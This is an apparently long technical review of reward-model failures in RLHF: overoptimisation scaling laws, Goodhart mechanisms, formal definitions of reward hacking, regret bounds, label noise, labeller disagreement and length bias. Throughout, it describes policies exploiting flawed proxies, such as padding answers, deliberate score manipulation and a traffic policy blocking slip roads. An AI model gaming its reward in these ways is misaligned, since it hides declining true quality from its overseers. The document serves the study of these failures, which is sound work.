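A 1.2-billion-parameter policy generated pairs of responses to the same prompt. The gold model scored both, and the researchers always marked the higher-scoring one as preferred. They made 100,000 comparisons this way and held out 10% for testing. They trained proxy reward models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the preference labels in the rest, not on the gold scores. They then optimised against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and recorded how the gold score changed.

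*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) uses this set-up. It explains that researchers generally choose a gold model much larger than the proxies to mimic real human preferences, which are too complex for a finite network to capture.

Write d for the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one, and set the starting policy's average gold score to zero. Two formulas fitted the gold scores well:

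best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The numbers α and β depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the researchers could calculate the KL divergence exactly, as log n − (n − 1)/n. They chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000 (a KL divergence of about 6) and only then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000 (about 10). The formula predicted the new results well, which is much better evidence than a good fit to existing data.

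In the best-of-n formula, α is the initial slope of the curve and β sets how quickly the curve bends down. The derivative, α − 2βd, is zero at d = α/(2β), where the gold score peaks at α²/(4β). The gain falls back to zero at d = α/β.

In an invented example, a weak proxy has α = 0.2 and β = 0.01, and a fragile proxy has α = 1.0 and β = 0.1.

| d | Samples needed (n) | Gold score, weak proxy | Gold score, fragile proxy |
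|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 6 | 0.19 | 0.90 |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 0.51 | 2.10 |
| 5 | about 2 × 10¹¹ | 0.75 | 2.50 |
| 10 | about 7 × 10⁴³ | 1.00 | 0 |

The weak proxy peaks at 1.0 when d = 10. The fragile one peaks at 2.5 when d = 5 but has lost all of that gain by d = 10. A comparison only at d = 10 would therefore favour the weak proxy, although it is worse at every distance below about 8.9. Stopping earlier avoids the fragile proxy's loss, but no stopping point gives more than 1.0 with the weak one.

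The lower half of the table is purely theoretical, since nobody can draw 10⁴³ responses. Over the range that Gao and colleagues tested, up to d of about 3.2, the fragile proxy would perform much better. Reinforcement learning can move the policy much further from its starting point, but it follows the other formula and uses far more KL divergence to get the same improvement, so the same d corresponds to different amounts of improvement under the two methods.

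### What more data and larger networks changed

With the number of training comparisons fixed at 90,000, larger proxies over-optimised less. In best-of-n sampling, both α and β changed smoothly as the proxy grew, and β fell. In reinforcement learning, the same α fitted proxies of every size, and only β needed to change.

More training data also improved gold scores and reduced over-optimisation, though α and β followed less tidy trends. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size stayed close to chance. The held-out loss was 0.686 with 2,000 comparisons and 0.655 with 8,000, compared with 0.693 (log 2) for a model that gives both responses a 50% chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.684 and did not improve the gold score, so the proxies needed more information rather than more training steps.

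A proxy this close to chance is an extreme case of under-alignment. It can barely rank ordinary responses from the policy whose outputs it was trained on, and neither light nor heavy optimisation against it gains much. Larger proxies did not need noticeably less data than small ones to get clearly above chance. Gao and colleagues add that some of their other internal results contradict this finding, so it may be specific to this set-up.

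They also suspected that two proxies with the same held-out loss would be equally robust to optimisation, regardless of model size or the amount of training data, and found weak evidence for this. If this held generally, a test on familiar data would be a good guide to how a proxy behaves under optimisation, and distinguishing under-alignment from over-optimisation would matter less in practice.

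A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty did not raise the gold score reached at a given KL divergence, so it worked like stopping early, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

One of their examples also shows how far the gold model is from r*. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small proxy scored "A sponge" highest among 10 samples, and a sentence about potholes damaging vehicles highest among 30,000. The gold model, whose scores the experiment treated as the truth, gave the sponge answer 0.48 and the pothole sentence 0.55.

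### Reading α and β

Gao and colleagues' analysis only partly supports the interpretation that α measures how well the proxy was aligned to begin with and β measures how badly a policy could exploit it later. Under this interpretation, under-alignment would show up in α and over-optimisation in β.

Their analysis starts from Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In 2018 Manheim and Garrabrant identified four mechanisms behind it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates one of them, regressional Goodhart, with a basketball team that picks players by height alone. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) gives short definitions of all four, which translate to reward models as follows:

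| Type | Why the proxy fails | Example in a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy is the goal plus noise, and selection favours lucky noise | Random scoring errors on ordinary answers |
| Extremal | The link between proxy and goal changes at the extremes | Longer answers are better up to a length that the policy then exceeds |
| Causal | The proxy goes with the goal but does not produce it | Informative answers tend to be long, so padding earns reward |
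| Adversarial | An agent games the proxy | The policy deliberately manipulates its own score |

In a simple model of regressional Goodhart, the proxy score is X + Z, where X is the gold score and Z is independent noise, both normally distributed. If selection raises the proxy score by some amount, the expected gold score rises by that amount multiplied by Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)). With equal variances, the gold score rises on average by half as much as the proxy score. Such a proxy would order 75% of random pairs correctly, so its U is 25%, but the expected gold score would keep rising however strong the selection.

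Gao and colleagues saw gold scores fall, so either the noise was of another kind or some other mechanism was involved. They think extremal Goodhart is mostly responsible for β. The proxy score itself rises roughly in a straight line with d, and they attribute the gap between its slope and α to regressional Goodhart. Causal Goodhart would look much the same, and both are errors on familiar responses, which fits the reading of α as a measure of initial alignment.

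This reading fits the reinforcement learning results poorly, because α barely changed across proxies that differed a thousandfold in size. If α measured under-alignment, it should have improved as larger networks learned the gold model's preferences better. The reinforcement learning formula also has an infinite slope at d = 0, and the researchers doubt that it holds there. Its α is the gold score at d = 1, well after optimisation starts.

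β is ambiguous too. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies a measure that equals the goal plus an error, and finds that the shape of the error's distribution decides the outcome. Normal errors produce only a weak effect. If very large errors are common enough (technically, if the error has a power-law tail thicker than the goal's), then among the top-scoring items a higher measure goes with a *lower* goal. This needs no unfamiliar responses at all. A few enormous mistakes on the training distribution would be enough, and U already counts those.

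Neither α nor β includes the labelling gap, because the gold model's preferences define the truth and its labels contain no errors. Gao and colleagues list this as the main limitation of their work. A proxy could have an excellent α and β and still miss the intended objective.

### When a bad proxy counts as a different failure

After 2022, researchers tried to define the failures formally, rather than by the shape of a curve. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, begin with a proxy that is the true reward with its sign flipped. Optimising it lowers the true reward, as in over-optimisation, but nobody would say that the policy had found a loophole, because the proxy was bad from the start.

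Their definition of reward hacking has two parts. First, the proxy must have a positive correlation r with the true reward across the situations and actions that a base policy produces. In RLHF, the base policy is the model before reinforcement learning. Second, a policy optimised for that proxy must have a lower true reward than the base policy. Failures that result from optimising an uncorrelated proxy therefore don't count as reward hacking.

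One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few automated cars can smooth the flow of human drivers. Average speed is a sensible proxy for short journey times because, in ordinary traffic, faster traffic usually means shorter journeys. The policy that maximised average speed used the automated cars to block the slip roads. Traffic on the motorway sped up, but the cars stuck behind them never reached their destinations.

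The RLHF experiment treated a large reward model's scores as the true reward and used a smaller reward model as the proxy. The true reward was 16.4 for the base policy and fell to 9.2 after training with no penalty. It was 16.8 with the best setting of the usual KL penalty and 16.9 with a penalty based on the χ² (chi-squared) divergence. That difference is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty, so the experiment mainly shows that some penalty is needed.

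They also prove a guarantee. Measure gains in standard deviations under the base policy. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence from the base policy. This assumes that the proxy has correlation r and that the optimised policy never does anything the base policy could not have done. From the definition of χ², the proxy gain can be at most √χ². The guarantee is therefore worth something only if the policy achieves more than a fraction √(1 − r²) of that maximum. For r = 0.9 the fraction is 44%, and for r = 0.3 it is 95%. A poorly aligned proxy leaves almost no room in which improvement is certain.

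The definition works well for excluding useless proxies, but it admits weak ones, including a proxy with a correlation of only 0.05. If training on such a proxy improves the policy slightly and then stalls, the disappointing result is due to under-alignment alone. It doesn't count as reward hacking because the policy still performs better than the base policy.

The correlation also pools all prompts, but training allows a reward model's scores to shift by a different constant on each prompt. A reward model could therefore have a U of zero and still correlate weakly with the true reward.

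### Equal on familiar data, different under pressure

If under-alignment were the only problem, reward models with the same accuracy on familiar data should be about equally good to optimise against. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this prediction. They pretrained a language model, T5, five times from scratch, changing only the random seed, and then trained five reward models from each copy with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and network size.

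The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs. The largest averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries and 69.2% on helpfulness, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.6 points. The researchers then had one reward model choose the best of several responses and the others score its choice. Reward models from a different pretraining run scored the chosen response much lower than the model that had chosen it. Two reward models from different pretraining runs chose different responses from the same 16 more than half the time, and using larger networks did not eliminate the disagreement.

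The models could have been equally accurate and still disagreed on many familiar pairs. Two models that are each right on 70% of pairs will disagree on 60% of them if their mistakes never coincide. Some of the later disagreement may therefore have existed before optimisation. Better evidence that optimisation had an effect is that agreement between the reward models fell as reinforcement learning went on, and fell furthest when the KL penalty was small.

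Eisenstein and colleagues used a larger T5 reward model and a separately trained language model for their overall evaluations instead of human raters, which assumes that such models can stand in for people. The disagreements between reward models are informative even without these evaluators, because two models that pick different responses cannot both have picked the single best one.

A held-out accuracy of about 70% left much uncertain about what would happen under optimisation. It also meant that the reward models disagreed with about 30% of the held-out labels, so they may well have been both under-aligned and prone to over-optimisation.

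### Why a low error cannot rule out high regret

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, asked whether a test on familiar data could ever guarantee a good policy. They measured a policy by its regret, which is the gap in true reward between it and the best possible policy, divided by the gap between the best and worst policies. If the best policy gets a reward of 10, the worst gets 0 and the trained one gets 7, the trained policy's regret is 30%.

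They measured a reward model's error as the average distance between its score and the true reward on the training distribution, divided by the range of the true reward. Unlike U, this error depends on the sizes of the scores as well as their order. They called a training distribution safe if *every* reward model with an error below a chosen level leads to a policy with regret below a chosen level.

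Their positive result is that a small enough error guarantees low regret, provided the training distribution gives every possible situation and action some probability. But the error must shrink in proportion to the probability of the rarest case. If the rarest prompt-response pair comes up once in a billion draws and regret must stay below 10%, their bound requires an average error below about 7 × 10⁻¹¹ of the reward range, which is far smaller than any preference dataset could achieve.

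The negative result fixes the allowed error first. Suppose a bad policy mostly produces responses whose total probability in the training data is below that error. A reward model can then score every other response correctly, give these responses a huge score, and still pass the test, but optimising against it produces the bad policy.

In a summary of the work, Lukas Fluri gives the example of a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. Its training data will contain refusals and harmful answers in ordinary prose, but hardly any harmful answers with a cat emoji in place of every space. A reward model could wrongly give these answers very high scores with almost no increase in its average error.

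A KL penalty does not remove the problem. The RLHF version of the theorem assumes that the starting policy gives every response some probability, and that every prompt has at least one bad response whose probability is sufficiently low. Under those assumptions, there is a reward model that predicts preferences well on the starting policy's responses but still leads to high regret after training with the penalty. The assumptions are plausible because language models concentrate their probability on a tiny fraction of possible responses.

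These results call for caution mainly because they describe the worst case. A distribution counts as unsafe if it allows a single pathological reward model, even one that no real training run would produce. Fluri says that deep learning usually does better than the worst case, and does not settle how many of the failures seen in practice have this cause. The theorem shows that a good score on familiar data doesn't prove a reward model is safe, but not that such scores are usually misleading.

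### Two tests and four outcomes

Developers can tell the two failures apart with two sets of human comparisons. They first test the reward model on fresh pairs from the training distribution, with new prompts. They then test it on pairs of responses that the trained policy wrote, ideally for the same prompts.

Each accuracy needs its own yardstick, because pairs from a good policy are harder for everyone to judge. The simplest is the rate at which two people agree on the same set. Suppose, with invented figures, that people agree on 73% of the familiar pairs and 62% of the policy's pairs:

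| Accuracy on familiar pairs | Accuracy on the policy's pairs | Likeliest reading |
|---|---|---|
| 72% | 61% | No sign of either failure |
| 60% | 52% | Under-alignment, perhaps with damage from shift as well |
| 72% | 52% | Damage from shift, and possibly over-optimisation |
| 60% | 61% | Poor labels in the familiar set, or a policy whose responses the model judges unusually well |

In the top row, accuracy and human agreement both fall by 11 points, so the fall in accuracy is less alarming than it would be on its own. With 1,000 pairs in each set, the sampling error on the difference between two accuracies is about 2 points, so chance is unlikely to explain gaps as large as those in the other rows.

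When the reward model's accuracy is low on both the familiar pairs and the policy's pairs, developers should fix its errors on the familiar pairs first, because a stronger KL penalty or earlier stopping would keep the policy near responses that the reward model already misjudges. When accuracy is low only on the policy's pairs, those remedies make sense, as does collecting new labels on the policy's responses.

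Over-optimisation requires true quality to have fallen, so a reward model's poor accuracy on pairs of the policy's responses does not prove it. To check whether quality has fallen, people have to compare the trained policy with earlier versions of itself, as Bai's crowdworkers did. If they still prefer the latest version, the reward model has become unreliable but hasn't yet done any net harm.

The combination in the bottom row should be rare, and its cause is worth finding before trusting either number. For instance, someone may have retrained the reward model on the policy's responses.

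Even the best outcome is limited evidence. Random pairs seldom include the very rare errors that Fluri and colleagues' theorem relies on, and neither test can reveal a bias shared by the test and training labels.

### Where the boundary blurs

The procedure assumes a fixed training distribution, but developers change that distribution each time they retrain the reward model on the latest policy's responses. Before retraining, a mistake on those responses comes from distribution shift. If the mistake persists after retraining, it counts as under-alignment, because the responses are now part of the training distribution.

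After about five weeks of such updates, Bai and colleagues' reward model was 74% accurate on comparisons from the original model, 70% on comparisons gathered with best-of-n sampling, and 67% on comparisons from policies trained with RLHF. Its training data included all three kinds, so these are accuracies on familiar data. Bai and colleagues take the decline as a sign that better responses are harder to tell apart.

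In a controlled comparison with the same total amount of data, crowdworkers clearly preferred a policy whose reward model was trained on all three kinds of data to one whose reward model was trained only on the original kind.

Gao and colleagues use their formula to estimate what retraining the reward model can fix. If a policy covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score is d(α − β log d + β log k). With invented values of α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = 10, one stage ends at −1.5, which is worse than no training, and four stages end at 5.4. The improvement comes entirely from the β log k term. The α term does not change, so retraining does not remove regressional errors. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same as the policy improves, which may not hold if later responses are harder to rank.

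Even before retraining, the line between familiar and unfamiliar responses is less clear than the definitions suggest. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the responses in preference data generally don't come from the policy developers then train, so some shift exists from the start. Best-of-n sampling, by contrast, leaves the model unchanged, so every candidate is an ordinary response and only the selection is unusual.

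Bai's early policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure, a fault that could be called either under-alignment or over-optimisation. The researchers blamed over-optimisation for harmlessness, since the policy's harmlessness scores had reached the upper tail of the training data while its helpfulness scores were still in the normal range. But the fault also came from how they had collected labels. In the harmlessness conversations, crowdworkers picked the more *harmful* of two responses to continue with, so the reward model learned what to avoid, but its data contained few thoughtful replies to harmful requests. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem, and the researchers planned to have crowdworkers choose the best response in future.

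## 2023 to 2026: why reward models misjudge familiar responses

When a reward model matches 70% of held-out labels, the accuracy figure does not show why it misses the other 30%. On some of the missed pairs, the labellers disagreed, pressed the wrong key or judged by different standards. On others, the label was fine, but the network relied on a cue, such as length, that is only loosely correlated with quality. More careful labelling can reduce the first kind of error but may not reduce the second.

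### The agreement ceiling

The agreement ceiling is the highest accuracy that a reward model could reach on labels from people who disagree. A model reaches it by always giving the higher score to the response most labellers would choose. The ceiling equals the rate at which two labellers agree only in an extreme case, though researchers often treat the two as the same.

Suppose two labellers agree on 73% of pairs and every pair is equally hard. Each labeller independently picks the better response with probability q. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

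q² + (1 − q)² = 0.73, which gives q ≈ 0.84.

A perfect model always picks the better response, but held-out labels are correct only 84% of the time, so the model's measured accuracy is 84%. Two labellers agree less often, 73% of the time, because either of them can make a mistake.

When 84% of labels are correct, a reward model that picks the better response on a share a of pairs, with mistakes independent of the labellers', matches the label on 0.84a + 0.16(1 − a) of them. If its measured accuracy is 70%, it picks the better response on about 79% of pairs.

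Suppose instead that 46% of pairs are so clear that all labellers agree, and that labellers choose at random on the other 54%. Two labellers still agree on 73% of pairs (46% plus half of 54%). But no model can predict a random choice, so a perfect model also scores 73%.

| | Every pair equally hard | Clear pairs and coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Two labellers agree | 73% | 73% |
| Accuracy of a perfect model | 84% | 73% |
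| Where one response is better, a model measured at 70% picks it | 79.5% of the time | 93% of the time |

If the majority of labellers' choice matches r*, the model's U is about 20% in the first column and 7% in the second, although the measurements in both are identical. For an agreement rate A, the ceiling lies between A and (1 + √(2A − 1))/2 for any mixture of easy and hard pairs.

Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority vote of three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. If all comparisons were equally difficult, as in the first column, voting would raise the rate to about 78%. In the second column's case, the rate would stay at 72%, because voting can't help with coin tosses. The summaries therefore look closer to the equal-difficulty case, although a few points of sampling error would weaken that conclusion.

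In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts labelled each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. The paper calls this figure a "practical upper bound" and concludes that a model with 65.7% accuracy has closed most of the gap, with ambiguous pairs causing most of the remaining error. That follows if the experts' labels on the hard pairs are random. If all pairs are equally hard, a model could reach 83% accuracy against a single expert's label and 92% against the majority of three, so this model could still improve substantially.

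At least four labels per pair are needed to tell the two cases apart. With three, the chance that all the labels agree is (3A − 1)/2, which depends only on A, the chance that two agree. The formula gives 57% here, and the experts were unanimous on 57.8% of pairs.

Five labels per pair bring a different problem, because five people choosing at random also produce a majority. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' judgements of AI-generated graphic designs, derives two accuracy ceilings from the same five-person panels. A rater agrees with the panel's majority 74.1% of the time on average, and a model that is right on every clear pair and guesses on the split ones would score 76.7%. Random choices would give 69% for the first ceiling, and also for the second if a split means a 3–2 vote. Most of the distance between 50% and either ceiling could therefore arise without any shared taste. *TASTE*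 recommends breaking accuracy down by how far the raters agreed, which is more informative than either ceiling.

The ceiling also depends on the instructions labelers receive. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test set of responses to prompts with images, better instructions raised the share of comparisons without disagreement from 63% to 75%. Some of the earlier disagreements evidently came from the instructions rather than from differences of taste. A reward model tested on the old labels would have looked worse than it was.

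### Label noise

Random mistakes do less damage than one might expect. Suppose each label has a 20% chance of being the wrong way round, whatever the pair. If 90% of labellers truly prefer answer A to answer B, the share of labels favouring A is

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the difference between their scores falls from 2.2 to 1.05, but A still scores higher. Every other pair also keeps its order, because a preference above 50% stays above 50% as long as the flip rate is below one half. With enough data, random flips therefore leave U unchanged.

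But finding the better response in a near tie takes about 2.8 times as many labels when 20% of them are wrong. These errors also shrink large score differences more than small ones. A 60% preference becomes 56%, and the score difference falls by about 40%, from 0.41 to 0.24. A 99% preference becomes 79%, and the difference falls by about 70%, from 4.6 to 1.35. An appalling answer therefore scores much closer to a mediocre one than it should, and lowering β to make up for the average shrinkage does not restore the relative sizes of the differences.

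Systematic labelling errors can reverse which of two answers the labels favour. Suppose 60% of labellers would prefer the shorter answer if they read both carefully. Some of them hurry, so 30% of the choices that should go to the shorter answer go to the longer one, and 5% of those that should go to the longer answer go to the shorter one. The share of labels favouring the shorter answer is then 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.44. The overall error rate is 20%, but random errors at that rate would have left the shorter answer ahead by 56 to 44. More data with the same systematic errors would only strengthen the reward model's confidence in the wrong ranking.

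An overall noise rate is therefore a poor guide to harm, even when the rate is right. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, estimated noise in five public datasets:

| Dataset | Samples | Flagged | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 118,251 | 1,702 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | 28,264 | 1,013 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | 97,816 | 5,957 | 6.09% |
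| HH-RLHF | 321,600 | 125,334 | 38.97% |
| SHP | 355,456 | 169,809 | 47.77% |

HH-RLHF is the public release of the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic, and SHP comes from votes on Reddit comments. Pan and colleagues used Cleanlab, an open-source tool that flags labels that contradict a classifier's confident predictions. They estimated the noise as the share of samples flagged, but give few details of the classifier or settings they used.

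The two high figures are hard to believe as rates of random error. If 39% of HH-RLHF's labels had been flipped at random, even a perfect reward model would match only 61% of held-out labels. Bai and colleagues' reward model matched between 67% and 74% of their held-out labels. For SHP, the limit would be 52%, which would make the dataset almost useless.

Evaluating responses individually may explain part of this. HH-RLHF has 160,800 pairs, exactly half the number of samples in the table, so the tool apparently classified each response separately as "chosen" or "rejected". But a chosen response only has to be better than the other response in its pair. When both are bad, the less bad one is "chosen", and a classifier evaluating it alone will reasonably predict "rejected". The three datasets with low estimates come with ratings of individual responses, such as HelpSteer's helpfulness score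 from 0 to 4, which suit this kind of check much better.

Cleanlab also can't distinguish a mistake from a minority opinion. If labellers split 60 to 40 on a pair, the 40% in the minority may all be giving their honest opinion. If most labellers make the same mistake, a classifier trained on their labels will learn it, so Cleanlab won't flag it. Pan and colleagues ran their training experiments on the three datasets with low estimates, where they treated the existing labels as close to the truth and flipped some to create errors. They did not test the high estimates directly.

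### Labellers who want different things

The idea of noise assumes that there is one right label, which people sometimes miss. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studied cases where no single label is right. It uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the labeller was, which instructions they followed or what mood they were in. The reward model has to give each response a single score, so training must combine the conflicting preferences.

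They proved that Bradley-Terry training combines them by Borda count, a voting rule. A response's Borda count is its probability of winning a comparison with another response, averaged over the other responses and the hidden context. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a model that can give any response any score. Under those conditions, the learned scores rank responses in the same order as their Borda counts.

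In a hypothetical case, five labellers compare answers A, B and C to the same prompt. Three labellers prefer A to B and B to C, while the other two prefer B to C and C to A.

| Answer | Wins against the other two | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 0.60 | 1.24 |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 0.70 | 1.55 |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 0.20 | 0 |

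A beats each rival head to head, but B gets the highest score. The fitted reward model predicts that 58% of labellers prefer B to A, when only 40% do, and collecting more of the same data will not correct this error. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures that reward models inherit from the Borda rule, which can fail to select an option that beats every other.

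Whether B is the wrong answer depends on the intended objective. Nobody ranks B last, and two of the five labellers rank A last, so a designer who wants an acceptable compromise may be happy with B. The effect of C is harder to defend, because without C in the data, A beats B by 60 to 40 and gets the higher score. The order of two good answers can depend on which bad answers happened to be in the dataset. Labellers can also exploit the rule. If A's three supporters falsely rank B below C, B's count drops to 0.40 and A wins.

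Unlike this example, real preference datasets usually have two responses per prompt, so the network combines preferences through features that responses to many prompts share, not through repeated votes on a fixed list. The theorem describes the direction in which training pushes but doesn't predict the score of any particular response.

More seriously, comparisons don't record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Information about Pell Grants, US aid for students from low-income families, slightly annoys most users but is extremely valuable to the rest. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point of benefit from seeing it and 20% gain 20 points. Users gain 3.2 points on average, but only one in five prefers the answer that mentions the grants, so the reward model learns to score that answer lower.

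Another of the paper's theorems shows that a better training method can't fully solve this problem if it uses only comparisons. Any such deterministic method will get the order of average benefits wrong for some set of users, even with unlimited data. The paper also warns that giving more weight to strong feelings could be dangerous, because it could cater to the people with the most extreme preferences.

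Pooling is often harmless. If hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response, and that variation is reasonably well behaved, the learned scores rank responses correctly by average benefit. Tired or distracted labellers might add this kind of variation. The ranking can be wrong when the variation differs between responses, as it does with the Pell Grant answer, which divides people more sharply than the alternatives do.

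Siththaranjan and colleagues looked for the effect in HH-RLHF, where the hidden context is whether a label was for helpfulness or harmlessness. They trained one reward model on the helpfulness data, one on the harmlessness data and one on both. On held-out helpfulness pairs, the combined model's accuracy was 68.2%, compared with 72.6% for the helpfulness-only model. This 4.4-point gap is a fairly clean case of under-alignment, because the combined model had trained on pairs of the same kind. The researchers also tested pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The combined model scored the harmful response higher 25.1% of the time, compared with 3.7% for the harmlessness-only model. That difference is less relevant here, because the labellers saw different prompts.

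Even when labellers have the same instructions, the choice of whom to hire may matter. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) analysed MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons. The two experts gave different verdicts on 50.1% of the comparisons, counting ties as a verdict. On the 2,885 comparisons where the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowdworkers, the two groups still reached different verdicts 23.6% of the time and named opposite winners 9.2% of the time. A reward model that reproduced the crowdworkers' labels perfectly would therefore rank the two responses in the opposite order from the experts on about one in eleven of these comparisons.

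Expertise does not explain all of this, because a group of only two people can pick the worse response by chance. If all four labellers had the same tastes and each picked the better response 84% of the time, two pairs whose members agreed with each other would still name opposite winners about 7% of the time. Over the whole dataset, the share of opposite winners also ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on how one handles groups whose two members disagree.

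Jha also found that the two groups' majority labels differed on about half of all comparisons. This rate hardly changed with the gap in overall quality between the two models that wrote the responses (48% for closely matched models, 51% for the most unequal ones), so developers can't assume that comparing a strong model with a weak one will eliminate disagreement. Jha suspects that reward models inherit these differences between groups but did not train one to check.

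### Length as a shortcut

Apart from problems with the labels themselves, a reward model can also go wrong by learning an easy pattern in the labels instead of the reasons behind them. Length is the best-studied example. Stiennon and colleagues' reward model already undervalued edits that made a summary shorter. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found in *A Long Way to Go* that the reward models they built from Llama, a 7-billion-parameter language model, relied much more heavily on length.

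They used three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human judgements of answers to general questions. Stack's labels come from votes on answers to technical questions, and RLCD's are generated automatically by prompting a model for better and worse replies. The last column gives the average correlation between length and reward among eight responses to the same prompt.

| Dataset | Accuracy of always choosing the longer response | Accuracy of the reward model | Correlation of reward with length |
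|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

On WebGPT, a 7-billion-parameter reward model matched labellers' choices less than 6 percentage points more often than a rule of always picking the longer answer. Its scores also followed length far more closely than the labels did. Labellers chose the longer answer only slightly more often than the shorter one, yet length accounts for about half the variation in reward between answers to the same question (correlation 0.72, and 0.72² ≈ 0.52).

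A weak preference in the data can become a strong one in the model. Suppose a reward model scores two answers using only which one is longer. Longer answers win 55.7% of the time, so the score difference that best fits the data is only 0.23. But even a small difference settles the ranking, so the model ranks the longer answer first every time. No other rule using only this information would be more accurate, but the model is still wrong on 44.3% of such pairs, always in favour of the longer answer.

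Singhal and colleagues tracked each training pair over several passes through the data. On most pairs, the difference between the two scores stayed close to zero, so the model had learned little from them. Where the model was confident, it nearly always favoured the longer response, including on the overwhelming majority of pairs it got confidently wrong. The preceding explanation cannot fully account for these confident mistakes, since it would produce only hesitant ones, with score differences near 0.23. The researchers suggest that a small set of easy pairs, in which the longer answer wins, has a disproportionate influence on training.

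Reward models can favor longer responses even when long and short responses win equally often in the data. The researchers discarded pairs until this was true at every difference in length. On RLCD, the correlation between reward and length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. On WebGPT, the correlation vanished, but accuracy fell to 52.6%. The smaller dataset explains some of that drop, but the result also suggests the original model had learned very little besides length.

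The evidence against these reward models is how much of the gain in reward came from length. Reinforcement learning raised the average WebGPT reward by 0.82, but by only 0.02 when the researchers compared responses of similar length. A reward model can be right to favour longer answers, since they may contain more information. However, the researchers also trained a policy without a reward model, rewarding it only for getting close to a target length. Simulated judges preferred its WebGPT answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained on the learned reward. The judges were language models, which may also favour long answers, so the experiment doesn't prove that people would have judged the answers the same way.

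It is less clear how well newer reward models use such surface features. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten language models as reward models on HH-RLHF. None reached a ROC-AUC of 0.74. ROC-AUC measures how well scores separate two classes, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. When they supplied four extra numbers with each response (its length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal, and its similarity in meaning to the prompt), the best result rose to 0.84.

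All four features come from text that the networks could already read, so the labels cannot have been the only limit on the original scores. But the improvement does not show that the new models judge quality better. HH-RLHF's labellers often had good reason to prefer a refusal to a harmful answer, and knowing that a response is a refusal helps predict those choices. A model given the same information could also learn to reward refusals in general. A gain this large from four simple features also needs replication.

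### Intended and accidental features

Tone and eloquence are harder to measure than length. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo tag every response in HH-RLHF for 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were "targets" that the designers wanted the reward model to learn. The other 17, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, were "spoilers" that it might learn by accident.

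They then fitted a regression that predicts a response's reward from its features, with a separate baseline for each prompt. The coefficient of a feature, which they call its imprint, is the number of points it adds to the reward when the other tagged features stay the same. They did this for two public reward models from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. Both models were trained on three other datasets, but only one was also trained on HH-RLHF, so comparing them shows what that dataset changed.

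Training on HH-RLHF mostly worked as intended. Before training, harmlessness lowered a response's score by 0.85 points, and afterward it raised the score by 2.09. The effect of eloquence fell from 1.40 points to 0.81, which is still more than a third of the effect of harmlessness. Rewarding eloquence isn't necessarily an error, since a clear answer may be more helpful, and the regression can only separate eloquence from helpfulness as well as GPT-4 Turbo's tags do.

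The trained reward model misordered 26% of the pairs in HH-RLHF, even though it had trained on that dataset, so overfitting can't be responsible. Comparing the two models divides the pairs into four groups:

| Before and after training on HH-RLHF | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo sides with the human label |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 48% | 86% |
| Wrong, then right | 26% | 74% |
| Right, then wrong | 8% | 47% |
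| Wrong both times | 18% | 34% |

The last column excludes the 73% of pairs in the dataset on which GPT-4 Turbo's tags favoured neither response. Among the remaining pairs, the tags usually contradicted the human label on those that the reward model never got right.

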